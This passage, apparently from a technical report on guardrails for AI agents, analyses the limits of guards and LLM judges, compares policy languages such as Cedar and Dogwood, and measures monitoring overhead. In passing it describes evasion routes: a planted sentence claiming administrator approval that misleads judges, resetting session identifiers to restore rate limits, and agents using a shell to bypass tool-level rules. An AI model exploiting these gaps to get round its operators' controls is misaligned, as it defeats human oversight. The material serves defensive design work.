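Amer and colleagues address the first problem. Their result for monitors, described in the first section, has a counterpart for guards, which are programs that block or allow a model's outputs. If the model can produce every finite string, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning some algorithm correctly classifies every string as permitted or forbidden. If the policy is undecidable, every guard misclassifies infinitely many strings, and a guard that blocks every forbidden string also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

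The proof turns a perfect guard into an algorithm for checking the policy. Given any string, the algorithm tries prompts and random choices until the model produces that string. This search always ends because the model can produce every string. The algorithm then runs the guard on the prompt it found and the string.

The rule "Never output a program that would delete the database" is undecidable, unlike a list of banned phrases. For any program M, one can write a new program that first runs M and then deletes the database. The new program is harmful exactly if M eventually finishes, and no algorithm can determine for every M whether it finishes.

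A gate can avoid this problem by waiting for the harmful action. If it sees every action the running program takes and can block each one, it only has to recognise the command that deletes the database. Amer and colleagues distinguish this case from rules that the agent breaks by delivering text. If the agent emails the program to someone who runs it elsewhere, the gate has to judge the text before letting it through, and the rule is still undecidable.

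Guards may still make few mistakes in practice even when a rule is undecidable. If outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a perfect guard exists in principle, although it may be hard to find. Amer and colleagues also show that for any probability distribution over outputs and any error rate above zero, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. This guard allows the permitted outputs in a large finite set of likely ones and blocks everything else. However, a low average error rate offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the mistakes.

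We can therefore conclude little about R11 from the theorem until someone defines personal data. If the term means any name or number in a customer database, a program can check for it exactly. If it means anything that could help a reader identify a person, what counts depends on what the reader already knows. Emails also have limited length, so the main difficulty with R11 is the judge's mistakes.

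### How well judges perform

Ray tested 23 judges, including open models, commercial models and models trained as guards. Each judge scored the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo for how likely they were to violate a policy. Of these, 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were goals that attackers had hidden in the data.

The judges' AUC (area under the curve) ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. AUC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best judge ranked about one pair in seven wrong, and the worst about one in three. Larger models weren't consistently better.

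A gate also needs a threshold score above which it blocks a call. With Gemma-2-9B, a small open model with an AUC of 0.813, as the judge, a threshold meant to miss at most 10% of violations blocked 78% of harmless items. At a 5% target, the method blocked everything with every judge, because there were too few violations to set a more precise threshold.

These results don't measure how well judges would enforce R11. The judges saw short instructions without the surrounding conversation, and the labels recorded who wrote each instruction, not whether it looked dangerous. Some attackers' goals seem harmless unless one knows they came from an attacker. The sample was also small. Ray estimates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC would take about 270 to 2,000 items, depending on the judges. The judges included Claude Opus 4.5, but stronger models are now available.

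Two other tests gave better results, showing that context can help greatly, but only if the judge can use it. On a set of 60 hand-picked tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter model reached an AUC of 0.98 at detecting violations of a rule equivalent to R11. The other test used 123 pairs with identical calls and instructions. The two versions in each pair differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version the higher score in 116 pairs, while a 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and tied in the rest.

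Judges are also easy to mislead. Ray added a short sentence to the violations, which claimed that an administrator had approved the action. With a fixed threshold, the miss rate clearly rose for 8 of 11 judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points. The results for the other three, including two Claude models, were inconclusive. The added sentence would not affect a gate for R5, because that gate reads the recipient and the amount instead of judging text.

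### Stricter rules that a gate can enforce

A gate can sometimes enforce a stricter rule in place of the original. Schneider points out that a monitor for a stricter rule also enforces any rule it implies, although in the extreme case the monitor blocks everything.

| Original rule | Stricter rule | Harmless actions it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| .env has no influence on network traffic (strict R8) | Send nothing to the network after reading .env | Messages that the secret did not influence |
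| R11 | Email only approved recipients | All harmless emails to other people |
| R11 | Send other people only fixed messages that contain no personal data | Replies written for a particular person |

All three stricter rules are safety properties that a gate can check exactly. Another option for R11 is to block emails to unapproved recipients once the agent has read customer records. This rule isn't strictly stronger than R11, because it misses personal data that the user types into the chat.

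A gate can also combine an exact check with a judge. It can allow emails to approved recipients without examining the text, and use the judge only for the rest. The judge's mistakes about personal data then can't block an email to an approved recipient, but an attacker can still try to mislead the judge about other emails.

How strict the replacement should be depends on how valuable the blocked actions are. Amer and colleagues warn that blocking permitted outputs can cause harm by withholding information someone needs. For example, an agent that can email only approved recipients can't warn a new customer about a fraudulent charge.

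## Which common rules can current guardrail tools not state?

Most guardrail tools for agents can state R1, which concerns a single call, but leave the developer to handle rules about earlier calls. Apart from research systems such as FORGE and Agent-C, the main exception is Dogwood, a rule language that AWS released in late July 2026. Even Dogwood can't state R6, R8, R9, R10 or R12 exactly.

The table shows how nine tools handle the test rules. It uses three entries:

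- "Yes" means that an author can write the rule in the tool's own language or settings.
- "Code" means that someone has to write a program that either checks the rule or supplies a missing fact, such as a running total.
- "No" means that the tool can't enforce the rule.

| Tool and date | What it is | R1 | R2, R3 | R4, R5 | R7 | R11 | R6, R8, R9, R12 | R10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar (July 2026) | Access-control language | Yes | Code | Code | Code | Code | Code | No |
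| Dogwood (July 2026) | Cedar with history | Yes | Yes | Yes, within one session | Yes | Yes | Code | No |
| Rego under Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (version 0.3.1-beta) | General policy language with standard checkpoints for agents | Yes | Code | Code | Code | Yes | Code | No |
| Progent (April 2026) | Research language for tool permissions | Yes | Code | Code | Code | Code | Code | No |
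| AgentSpec (April 2026) | Research language for runtime rules | Yes | Code | Code | Code | Code | Code | No |
| Claude Code permission rules (April 2026) | Settings of a coding agent | Yes | Yes, by asking each time | No | No | No | No | No |
| Claude Code hooks (April 2026) | Programs that the harness runs at set points | Code | Code | Code | Code | Code | Code | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK (April 2026) | Toolkit with guardrail functions | Code | Code | Code | Code | Code | Code | No |
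| NeMo Guardrails (April 2026) | Toolkit for programming checks around a model | Code | Code | Code | Code | Code | Code | No |

Every entry in the last column is "No" because no gate can make a confirmation arrive. A "Yes" for R11 means that the rule can call a classifier, which still makes mistakes.

Claude Code's permission rules handle R2 and R3 without memory. If the user has to approve each transfer just before it runs, every approval covers exactly one transfer. Asking before every deletion is stricter than R2, which needs only one approval per session. The drawback is the number of prompts. Wang and colleagues note that a single request to restructure code can trigger dozens, and that users who choose "always allow" to avoid them silently widen what the agent may do.

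### Three reasons why a rule doesn't fit

A missing rule may call for a better language, a better event log or better-labelled events, depending on what the tool lacks:

- **The operator.** Cedar has no way to refer to an earlier call. Dogwood does, but it can't follow data through any number of copies, as R8 requires.
- **The events.** Rego can count and add up a list of earlier transfers, but the Agent Control Specification doesn't keep such a list. Dogwood can count emails, but only those in the current session, so it can't enforce R12.
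- **The field.** Dogwood's events record who made each call, but not which agent started that one. R9 needs this information.

### Cedar decides each request by itself

Cedar is an open-source language that AWS developed for access control. A policy permits or forbids an action by some principal (a user or program) on some resource, and its conditions can also read a set of extra facts called the context. Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, and a "forbid" policy overrides a "permit" policy. If an agent has a dedicated tool for pushing code, R1 takes two lines:

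```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"push", resource)
when { context.input.branch == "main" };
```

Cedar returns the same answer to identical requests, whatever happened between them, as InfoQ explains. This makes decisions easy to reproduce in an audit, but it means Cedar can't enforce R2 alone. The application that calls Cedar has to record approvals and add a field such as "approved" to the context.

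The "approved" field must come from a program the agent can't influence. In AWS's system, for example, context.input contains the tool call's arguments, which the model writes. If "approved" were one of those arguments, the agent could set it to true.

AWS nevertheless chose Cedar for AgentCore, its service for running agents, because people can read the policies and AWS can analyse them with automated reasoning. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, is also adopting Cedar. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, explains that programs can reliably compare two Cedar policies, that the language is an open standard, and that it could eventually support rules about history.

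### How Dogwood adds history

Dogwood handles the record-keeping that Cedar leaves to the application. A Dogwood policy can contain a "when temporal" block, whose conditions refer to earlier events. The interpreter evaluates these conditions and puts the result in a context field, and Cedar then makes the decision. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, so a company can add temporal conditions to some rules without changing the rest.

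The operators are shorthand for formulas in a part of MFOTL, the logic introduced earlier that includes time limits and data values. AWS documents four of these operators for AgentCore.

| Operator | Meaning | Test rules that use it |
|---|---|---|
| formerly within | A matching event occurred in the time window | R2, R7 |
| since within | A condition has held since some event in the window | R3 |
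| count | The number of matching events | R4 |
| sum | The total of a field over matching events | R5 |

A condition must also specify which kind of event it matches. Events of all three kinds include the call's input fields, the principal, the resource, a request number and the session identifier.

| Event | When the engine records it | Extra fields |
|---|---|---|
| request | It authorises a call | None |
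| response | The tool succeeds | The tool's output |
| error | The engine denies the call or the tool fails | None |

R7 needs response events because the account number is in the lookup's output. R2 works only if approvals are tool calls, because the engine records nothing else. If a user approves by typing "go ahead" in a chat window, Dogwood has no event to match.

The choice between requests and responses is easy to get wrong. A condition on requests also matches the call the engine is currently checking. Suppose a policy forbids a transfer if there was another in the last minute. If it looks for requests, each transfer matches its own request and is blocked, as AWS warns. Looking for responses instead lets the first transfer through, but it can also let through a second that starts before the first has finished.

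The same gap affects AWS's policy for R3, as an earlier section showed. The underlying logic offers a way to close it, which is to count the transfer requests since the last approval:

transfer → once approve ∧ [COUNT of t, where ¬approve since (transfer request at time point t)] = 1.

The count always includes the current request, so a count of one means no other transfer has used the approval. A second transfer raises the count to two even if the first is still in progress. This formula needs three temporal operators ("once", "since" and the count), the most AgentCore allows in one policy. AWS's guide contains no policy of this form, so anyone deploying it would have to test whether AgentCore accepts it.

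### A complete policy for R5

The following policy adapts AWS's example of a total budget to give each recipient a separate limit. The tool's name is invented, and amounts are in whole dollars.

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long).
    (sum a for (a: Long), (t: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h
        (AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer"::request{
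          eventResource: resource,
          input.toAccount: context.input.toAccount,
          input.amount: a
        } && tp(t)))) == spent
    && spent > 5000
};
```

| Part of the policy | Meaning |
|---|---|
| forbid (…) | Block a transfer by any principal if the condition below is true. |
| when temporal | The condition may refer to earlier events in the session. |
| exists (spent: Long) | Use the name "spent" for a whole number, the total. |
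| sum a for (a: Long), (t: Timepoint) | Add up the amounts a, with one entry for each position t in the trace. |
| formerly within 24h | Look back over the last 24 hours. |
| ::request{…} | Match transfers that the engine authorised, plus the current one. |
| eventResource: resource | Match only events on the same resource. AWS requires this line in every temporal condition. |
| input.toAccount: context.input.toAccount | Match only transfers to the same account as the current one. |
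| input.amount: a | Take the amount from each matching transfer. |
| tp(t) | Record the position of the event, so that two equal transfers count twice. |
| == spent && spent > 5000 | Call the total "spent", and block the transfer if it is over $5,000. |

The operator must also write a "permit" policy for transfers, because the engine denies everything that no policy permits. The table shows the decisions for four transfers on the same day.

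| Proposed transfer | Total for that recipient | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 to Ann | $3,000 | Allow |
| $3,000 to Ben | $3,000 | Allow |
| $2,000 to Ann | $5,000 | Allow |
| $1 to Ann | $5,001 | Deny |

Without the line about toAccount, the total after the second transfer would be $6,000, and the engine would block it.

This policy uses a rolling 24-hour window, whereas "per day" in R5 may mean a calendar day. The rolling version is stricter. Every transfer since midnight falls in the last 24 hours, so an agent that obeys the rolling limit also obeys the daily one. But if it sends Ann $5,000 at 18:00, it has to wait until 18:00 the next day to send more.

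### What the limits exclude

AgentCore limits each policy engine to 25 temporal policies, each policy to three temporal operators, and each time window to 24 hours. The history available to a policy covers one session, and the program that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier.

**Sessions.** The last of these limits rules out R12. After an agent has sent 100 emails, the caller can reset the count to zero by starting a new session. AWS says that such limits are not a security control against a determined caller. A new session weakens some rules but not others, depending on whether the history permits something or forbids it.

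| Rule | What earlier events do | Effect of a new session |
|---|---|---|
| R2, R3 | An approval permits a call | Blocks the call until a new approval |
| R7 | A lookup permits a transfer | Blocks the transfer until a new lookup |
| R4, R5, R12 | Earlier calls use up a limit | Restores the full limit |
| Send nothing outside after reading confidential data | A read forbids messages | Lifts the ban |

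An attacker who can choose the session identifier therefore gains nothing under R2 or R7, but can get around the limits and the ban. An administrator can cause the same effects by accident. When someone adds or changes a temporal policy, AgentCore ends all the engine's active sessions, so the agents start again with an empty history.

If a trusted harness gave all of an agent's runs the same session identifier, the engine would treat them as one long session and could count emails across runs. But an approval from one run would then count in the next, which R2 forbids. This method also requires sessions that stay open for at least a day and a gateway that every run shares.

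AWS announced, alongside Dogwood, a separate feature for rate limits at the gateway. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes the gateway as the place for limits that hold regardless of how an agent behaves. A company can also have its email service enforce R12, since the service receives the emails from every session.

Approvals and lookups expire after at most 24 hours, which is usually reasonable. But a ban on sending messages after a confidential read also expires, so a long-running agent could read a file and send its contents two days later. The 24-hour window is also too short for weekly budgets and for the rule from an earlier section that limits withdrawals over 31 days.

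For R6, a 24-hour window makes the rule stricter. If the gate allows a refund only when the last 24 hours contain at least as many payments as refunds, including the new one, then refunds can never outnumber payments over the whole run. This is because the 24 hours before the latest refund contain enough payments, as do the 24 hours before the latest refund outside that window, and so on back to the start. These windows don't overlap, and together they cover every refund. But customers often ask for refunds days after they pay, and the gate would block most of those refunds.

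R6 may also exceed AgentCore's limit of three operators per policy. It compares two counts, each containing a "formerly within", so it needs four operators if AgentCore counts all of these towards the limit. A policy author can't split the comparison into separate policies, because deciding whether a refund is allowed requires both counts.

Many other rules can be split into several policies. Suppose a release needs four separate checks. A single "permit" policy would need four operators, but four "forbid" policies can enforce the same rule, each blocking the release while one check is missing. Any "forbid" overrides a "permit", so the release goes ahead only after all four checks are done.

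Splitting a rule into several policies uses up the limit of 25 policies faster. AWS's example of a fixed sequence of three calls takes two temporal policies, one for each step that depends on another. Two calls that exclude each other also take two, one for each order. Even so, 25 should be enough for most coding projects. The instruction files that Zheng and colleagues studied contained about 21 policies per repository, and only 16% of those, or three or four, were cross-event rules.

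Finance may need more temporal policies. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, reports that the mortgage technology company LoanLogics wants to check its agents against thousands of policies from lenders' regulators, investors and banks. If there were 3,000 and only 1% depended on history, LoanLogics would need 30 temporal policies.

**Different approvers.** A rule may require approval from two different managers. AgentCore's "count" operator can require two approvals, but it can't check whether the same manager gave both. The events contain the principal, but AgentCore's documentation doesn't include an operator that counts different values. According to InfoQ, the open-source language has one. If there are only a few managers, the policy can name them and require an approval from each of two.

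### What Dogwood's roadmap would add

InfoQ lists three planned additions:

- **Windows tied to the clock**, such as a calendar day. These would let an author state the calendar version of R5 exactly.
- **Rules about what must eventually happen.** An author could then write R10, but the gate would still be unable to enforce it. The engine could at best report payments that have waited too long.
- **Rules for several agents**, covering handoffs and locks. A lock would cover the rule that only one sub-agent may edit the database at a time. R9 would also need events that identify each agent's caller and permissions.

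None of the three would carry history from one session to the next, so R12 would still need an outside mechanism. They also would not add labels that spread from file to file, which R8 requires.

### Microsoft's specification leaves history to the host

The Agent Control Specification (ACS) from Microsoft standardises eight checkpoints at which an agent consults its rules, including those before and after each model call and each tool call, and one at the end of the session. At each checkpoint, the harness sends a "snapshot" of the current situation. ACS adds any classifier results, passes everything to a policy engine, and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, deny or escalate. The rules can be written in Rego, an established language for policies in cloud systems.

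Microsoft motivates the design with a rule that depends on what the agent has already done. An agent can safely post a meeting summary to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the same access becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Ordinary access control can't express this rule because it checks only whether the agent may use Slack.

ACS doesn't store the confidential read either. It runs each check independently, so the snapshot must contain any earlier tool calls, approvals or sensitivity labels that the rule needs. If the harness sends only the current call, Rego can't enforce the rule about Slack. If it sends a full list of earlier calls with their times, Rego can enforce R2, R4, R5 and R7, and R6 too if the list goes back far enough. The rules are then written in a shared language, but their correctness depends on record-keeping code that each team writes for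 its own harness.

This division makes ACS more flexible than Dogwood in some ways. A harness can include emails from other sessions in the snapshot, which is enough for R12, and can use any time window. ACS also has fields for a tool's security labels and clearance, so it can block a call when the labels don't match. For R8, the harness still has to work out which files now contain data from .env. The checkpoint at the end of a session could report payments that had no confirmation, as a substitute for R10.

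### Progent and AgentSpec

Two well-known research languages also focus on the current call. Progent's rules refer to tool names and argument values, as in "send_email only to addresses at this company". *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) describes Progent's policies as able to become narrower during a run. That suits a permanent ban, such as "send nothing after the user revokes permission". But narrowing alone can't enforce R2, R3 or R4, because these rules later allow calls they previously forbade. Under R4, the gate may block a transfer at 10:04 and allow it at 10:06.

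An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule could apply before a transfer, check whether the recipient is unknown, and if so, ask the user. Developers write the conditions as functions in ordinary code, so a condition can look up earlier steps or a stored total. AgentSpec can therefore enforce most of the test rules, but for rules about history, the important logic is in the function, not the AgentSpec rule. Someone who reads only "before a transfer, check under_daily_limit" can't tell whether the limit is per recipient or whether it includes transfers in progress.

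### Actions that never reach the engine

All of these tools can check only what passes through them. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 ways an agent's decision can have an effect, and only one is a call to a remote tool through a gateway. An agent can also run a script that opens a network connection, leave a program running in the background, or schedule a task for later.

An agent with a shell can get around a rule that covers only the email tool, as an earlier section showed. A richer rule language wouldn't prevent this, but the agent's operator could block direct connections so that the email tool is the only way to send a message.

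A monitor inside the operating system's kernel records nearly all of these actions, but in less detail. Toyoda and colleagues point out that such records don't include the content of messages. For example, the monitor might record that a program connected to a bank's server, but not the recipient or the amount, both of which are needed to check R5. A gateway records these fields but misses some events. An operator with rules about both amounts and hidden actions may therefore need both.

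### Who writes the rules in production systems

The survey by Wang and colleagues describes 14 policy layers in production systems as of April 2026. A policy layer is one way of setting rules, so Claude Code has three: its instruction file, its hooks and its list of blocked commands.

End users write the rules in 4 of the 14 layers. In most of the others, developers or administrators write them in configuration files, code or a settings page. Nine layers have rules for whole tools or resources, such as "never use this command". Only three have rules for particular actions or arguments, compared with 7 of the 13 research papers on policies in the survey. R5 and R7 depend on the amount and the account number, so a layer that can only switch the transfer tool on or off can't state either rule, even if it has a perfect record of the past.

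Enforcement varies just as much. In 5 of the 14 layers, it depends entirely on the model reading the rule and following it. An author can write any of the twelve test rules in these layers, including R12, but the model has to remember and count correctly, and an attacker's text may cause it to ignore the rule. Other layers use separate rule engines, hooks or the operating system, which don't rely on the model to follow the rule. Wang and colleagues found that the most reliable methods generally require a programmer or an administrator, so ordinary users end up with the least reliable ones.

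None of the 21 production systems in the survey let users attach trust labels to data, although eight research papers proposed ways to do so. A monitor needs such labels for R8. The survey relied mostly on public documentation, so some systems may use labels internally.

The survey also classifies 11 of the 14 layers as static, meaning that nobody changes their rules during a run. A static rule can still depend on history. R3, for example, is static because its wording stays the same while the monitor's state changes.

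Newer products are designed to make formal rules easier to write. AWS Greenlight, released as a preview in December 2026, uses a language model to draft policies from a company's procedures and records of tool calls. Pogorelec reports that it flags conflicting rules and shows which recorded calls a change would have blocked, before anyone approves the change. Greenlight can send approved policies to AgentCore's gateway. Support for multi-agent systems, which R9 would need, is planned but not yet available.

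### Why not write every rule as a hook?

A hook can run any program, so it can make any computable check on the information available to it. For R12, a hook could look up today's email count in a database, block the call if the count is 100, and otherwise add one. This takes a few lines of code and, unlike Dogwood, works across sessions. For one rule in one agent, a hook may well be the best choice.

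Those few lines of code can still fail in ways that are hard to notice. If two emails are sent at once, the hook may read a count of 99 for both. The count may reset at midnight in a different time zone from the one the rule's author intended. If the database is unavailable, the hook may crash, and the harness may then let the email through. A rule engine has to solve these problems too, but it can solve them once for all rules.

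Microsoft objects that custom checks are usually written into application code, where they are hard to audit and reuse. Each toolkit for building agents has its own kind of hook, so a company that uses three toolkits may have to write the same rule three times. A security team then has to read three programs to check whether they enforce the same limit. Separating the rules from the application avoids this. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* makes the same argument for Cedar, saying that people can change, audit and reuse a policy without touching the application.

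Hooks are also hard to analyse automatically. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever allow a particular call, for the same reason that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it finishes. Cedar avoids this problem by leaving out most features of a programming language. Cedar's analysis tools cannot be used on Dogwood's temporal conditions, so the main advantages of these conditions over hooks are that they are short, have a standard form and come with an event log.

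That log takes considerable work to build. AWS offers the open-source version of Dogwood for testing only. According to InfoQ's summary of its instructions, a real system would need trusted timestamps, authenticated events, consistent names, durable storage and separate histories for each customer. A hook for R4 or R5 needs most of these too.

A company can also keep the decisions in a policy language and use code only to supply facts. For R12, a small program would count the day's emails across all sessions and add the number to Cedar's context, and the policy would forbid an email once the number reaches 100. An auditor could read the limit in the policy, and a manager could change it without a programmer. The auditor would still have to check the counting program, but several rules and agents could share that program.

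## What does a richer rule language cost in monitoring and analysis?

A richer rule language can make the gate use more time and memory for each call, and it can leave the operator unable to check the rules by computer before using them. The second problem can occur without the first. For some rules, the gate does a single addition per event, yet no algorithm can determine whether such a rule will ever block anything.

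### Time and memory per event

In the table, n is the number of events so far. The last column gives test rules that each kind of monitor can handle.

| Type of monitor | Work per event | Memory | Test rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | One table lookup | Fixed | R2, R3 |
| Past-time temporal formula with m operators | m small updates | m bits | R2, R3 |
| Deterministic visibly pushdown automaton | One lookup, plus a push or a pop at calls and returns | One stack symbol for each open call | R9 |
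| A counter or flag for each key | Finding the key, then one update | Grows with the number of keys | R5, R7 |
| MFOTL | Grows with the facts stored for the time window | Polynomial in n at worst | R4, R5, R7 |
| General context-free grammar | Up to about n²/2 steps for each grammar rule | About n²/2 bits for each grammar symbol | None |

Most of these monitors need very little memory or computation. Under R9 with ten permissions, each waiting agent adds 10 bits to the stack, so a chain of 1,000 nested sub-agents takes 1.25 kilobytes. For rules like R5, Ray's method finds the counter for one of a million keys with about 20 comparisons. Labels also add little. Zheng and colleagues store up to 64 labels for each file or process as a single 64-bit number, and ActPlane passes them on with one operation that combines two such numbers.

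MFOTL can cost much more, because its formulas can combine stored facts. Suppose a transfer requires that a lookup has returned the account and that some manager has approved transfers in general. One way to write the condition is

for some m: (once returned(a) ∧ once approved(m)).

For this formula, a monitor that works from the inside outwards builds a table of all pairs of account and manager. With 1,000 accounts and 50 managers, there are 50,000 pairs. An equivalent formula is

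once returned(a) ∧ for some m: once approved(m).

The monitor now needs only the 1,000 accounts and a yes or no for the approval. Basin and colleagues recommend this kind of rewriting to MonPoly's users. They also point to monitors that handle temporal logic without data values and whose memory use hardly depends on how many events arrive per second.

Dogwood uses part of MFOTL, and according to InfoQ, its evaluation time can depend on the length of the event log. If an agent makes a call every five seconds for 24 hours, and each call adds a request and a response, the log contains 34,560 events. An engine that reread the whole log for each of the three operators in 25 policies would check about 2.6 million events per call, which would take a quarter of a second at 100 nanoseconds per check. If one operator contains another, the engine may have to look back through the log again from each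 event. A single policy could then need about 600 million checks, or one minute. An engine for long sessions should therefore store intermediate results and update them, as MonPoly does.

### General context-free rules and matrix multiplication

In a visibly pushdown automaton, each event determines whether to push or pop. Under a general context-free rule, the event alone may not be enough to decide. Suppose an agent can toggle switches 1 and 2, and may end its session only if the second half of its toggles repeats the first half in reverse order. After "1, 2, 2", the agent may be one toggle away from the end, or it may have just finished the first half of "1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1". The monitor has to track both possibilities. None of the twelve test rules requires this, but some grammars do.

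The standard method uses grammar rules of the form X → Y Z, which means that a stretch of events of type X can consist of a stretch of type Y followed by one of type Z. For each type X, the monitor keeps a table whose entry X(i, j) is 1 if the events from position i up to, but not including, position j form a stretch of type X. By the grammar rule, X(i, j) is 1 if Y(i, k) = 1 and Z(k, j) = 1 for some position k between i and j.

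Matrix multiplication has the same form. The entry in row i and column j of the product of Y and Z is

Σₖ Y(i, k) · Z(k, j),

which is above zero exactly when such a k exists. The complication is that the table for X may depend on tables that themselves depend on X. In 1975, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant showed how to organise the whole calculation into matrix products anyway. Checking a trace of n events then takes roughly as long as multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns.

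The schoolbook method for multiplying such matrices takes about n³ steps, and decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm for it. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that on 24 November OpenAI released a proof that 9/4 is the exact exponent. For a trace of 10,000 events, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, but these figures ignore constant factors, which can be large for fast matrix methods. The proof limits how fast Valiant's approach can be, but it doesn't rule out a faster way to recognise context-free languages without matrix products.

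A gate gains little from this progress, because Valiant's method needs the whole trace at once and a gate has to decide after every event. Rerunning the method each time would take on the order of n · n^2.25 = n^3.25 steps over the whole run. Extending the tables by one column per event takes fewer steps, about n³/6 in total for each grammar rule. Valiant's method is useful for auditing finished runs.

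Even the slow method might be fast enough for an agent. At the 10,000th event, it takes about 50 million steps for each grammar rule, or 0.05 seconds at a billion steps per second. At the 100,000th event, it takes about 5 seconds for each grammar rule.

### Measured overheads

Measured overheads are mostly below 15%, even on workloads that don't wait for a language model. Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane with rules loaded but none firing. Galletta tested BPFence on the web server nginx and collected results for similar tools.

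| Monitor | Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| ActPlane, 32 rules | Replay of 68 actions by an agent | 1.9% |
| ActPlane, 32 rules | Compiling the Linux kernel | 6.5% |
| ActPlane, 100 rules | The same two workloads | At most 8.4% |
| BPFence, two policies combined | Web server under heavy load | 5.5% |
| BPFContain | Web server | 12.7% to 14.3% |
| Tetragon | Starting programs | 9.8% |
| Falco | Starting programs | 10.0% |

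The workloads and computers differ, so we can't use the table to rank the tools. But Falco and Tetragon, whose rules use only the current event, have no less overhead than the two tools that store information about earlier events. This suggests that intercepting an event adds more overhead than storing information about it.

Galletta's detailed measurements support this explanation. Opening and closing a file takes 1,318 nanoseconds without a monitor. BPFence adds 240 nanoseconds for a policy with one clause, and about 70% of that goes into finding the file's full path. Each further clause adds about 3 nanoseconds, and each fact about the past adds about 19.

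Some single operations become many times slower but still take little time. With 100 rules, ActPlane raises the time to open a file from 0.58 to 13.4 microseconds, a factor of 23. A command that opens 1,000 files would therefore take about 13 milliseconds longer. Zheng and colleagues put one language model turn at 2 to 10 seconds, so the delay is at most about 0.6% of a turn.

R11 probably takes the most computation to check at run time of all the test rules, even though it needs no memory. If another language model judges whether an email contains personal data, each check requires an extra model call. A monitor that runs a general solver can also be slow. Agent-C, for example, sets a limit of two minutes for each solver check.

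### Questions to ask about a rule before using it

Two questions cover much of what an operator might want to check:

- **Can the rule ever fire?** If no trace breaks it, the rule probably contains a mistake, such as the name of a tool that doesn't exist.
- **Is one rule set contained in another?** Rule set A is contained in rule set B if B allows every trace that A allows. This shows whether an edit to the rules permits anything new.

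For finite automata, a program can answer both questions by searching through states. For example, under R3 each approval covers one transfer, while a looser rule requires only some earlier approval. To compare them, the program runs both automata side by side and lists every combination of states they can reach.

| Shortest trace to this combination | Next transfer under R3 | Next transfer under the looser rule |
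|---|---|---|
| No events | Deny | Deny |
| approve | Allow | Allow |
| approve, transfer | Deny | Allow |

In every row where R3 allows a transfer, the looser rule allows it too, so R3 is contained in the looser rule. The reverse does not hold, because the looser rule allows "approve, transfer, transfer" (last row), which R3 forbids. The program's check covers traces of every length, because longer traces only return to these three combinations.

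The next table shows when an algorithm can answer the two questions for every rule of a given type. Ray proved the result for separable rules with rising counters and applied a classic result on two-counter machines to safety rules. The other rows are standard results.

| Type of rule | Can it ever fire? | Is one rule set contained in another? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | Yes | Yes |
| Past-time temporal logic | Yes | Yes |
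| Deterministic visibly pushdown automata | Yes | Yes, if both push and pop on the same events |
| Deterministic register automata that only test equality | Yes | Yes |
| Separable rules with rising counters | Yes | The theorem doesn't cover this |
| One counter that can fall and be tested for zero | Yes | No |
| Two such counters | No | No |
| General context-free grammars | Only if the grammar describes the forbidden traces | No |
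| MFOTL | No | No |

"No" means that no algorithm works for all rules of that type, although many particular rules are easy to analyse. For rules with one counter, containment is harder than firing because it involves comparing two rules, each with its own counter.

### Why two falling counters defeat analysis

Ray's proof uses a simple kind of computer called a two-counter machine, or Minsky machine. Its programs have three types of instruction:

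- Add one to a counter and go to a given instruction.
- If a counter is zero, go to one instruction. Otherwise subtract one and go to another.
- Halt.

These machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts. Ray turns each program into a safety rule:

1. The monitor has one state for each instruction, plus the two counters.
2. Each "tick" event makes the monitor carry out one instruction.
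3. Reaching the halt instruction breaks the rule.
4. A "safe" event moves the monitor to a state from which it allows everything, so some runs always comply.

Some trace breaks this rule if and only if the program halts. No algorithm can decide, for every such rule, whether any trace breaks it, because that would solve the halting problem. The gate can still enforce the rule easily by executing one instruction per event and blocking any tick that would reach the halt instruction.

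If rules can compare two counters with each other, the problem remains even when counters can only rise. Two rising counters can then replace one falling counter, as with payments and refunds under R6.

### A fragment that a program can analyse

Ray also describes a class of rules for which an algorithm can always determine whether a rule fires. A rule set in this fragment consists of separate components of three kinds:

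- Register monitors with a fixed number of states, which compare data values only for equality.
- Monitors that keep a small state and some rising counters for each key, where each event names a single key.
- A fixed list of global counters that only rise.

Rules may compare a counter, or a counter plus the current amount, only with a fixed number. No component may read another's state.

The problem of whether a rule in this fragment can fire is in PSPACE, which means that a program can solve it with an amount of memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the rules. It may still take exponential time. The method makes the infinite search finite in several steps:

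1. Counters stop just above their caps, as saturating counters do.
2. For rules with keys, one key is enough. If a run breaks the rule for Ann, deleting the events about everyone else leaves a shorter run that still breaks it.
3. For registers, the program records only which values are equal.
4. The program can search each component separately, because every component has a defined response to every event, and so none can prevent another from reaching a violation.

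For R5, with a cap of 500,000 cents, the search only has to consider one recipient and 500,002 counter values instead of an unlimited number of each. It soon finds a violation, such as a single transfer of $5,000.01.

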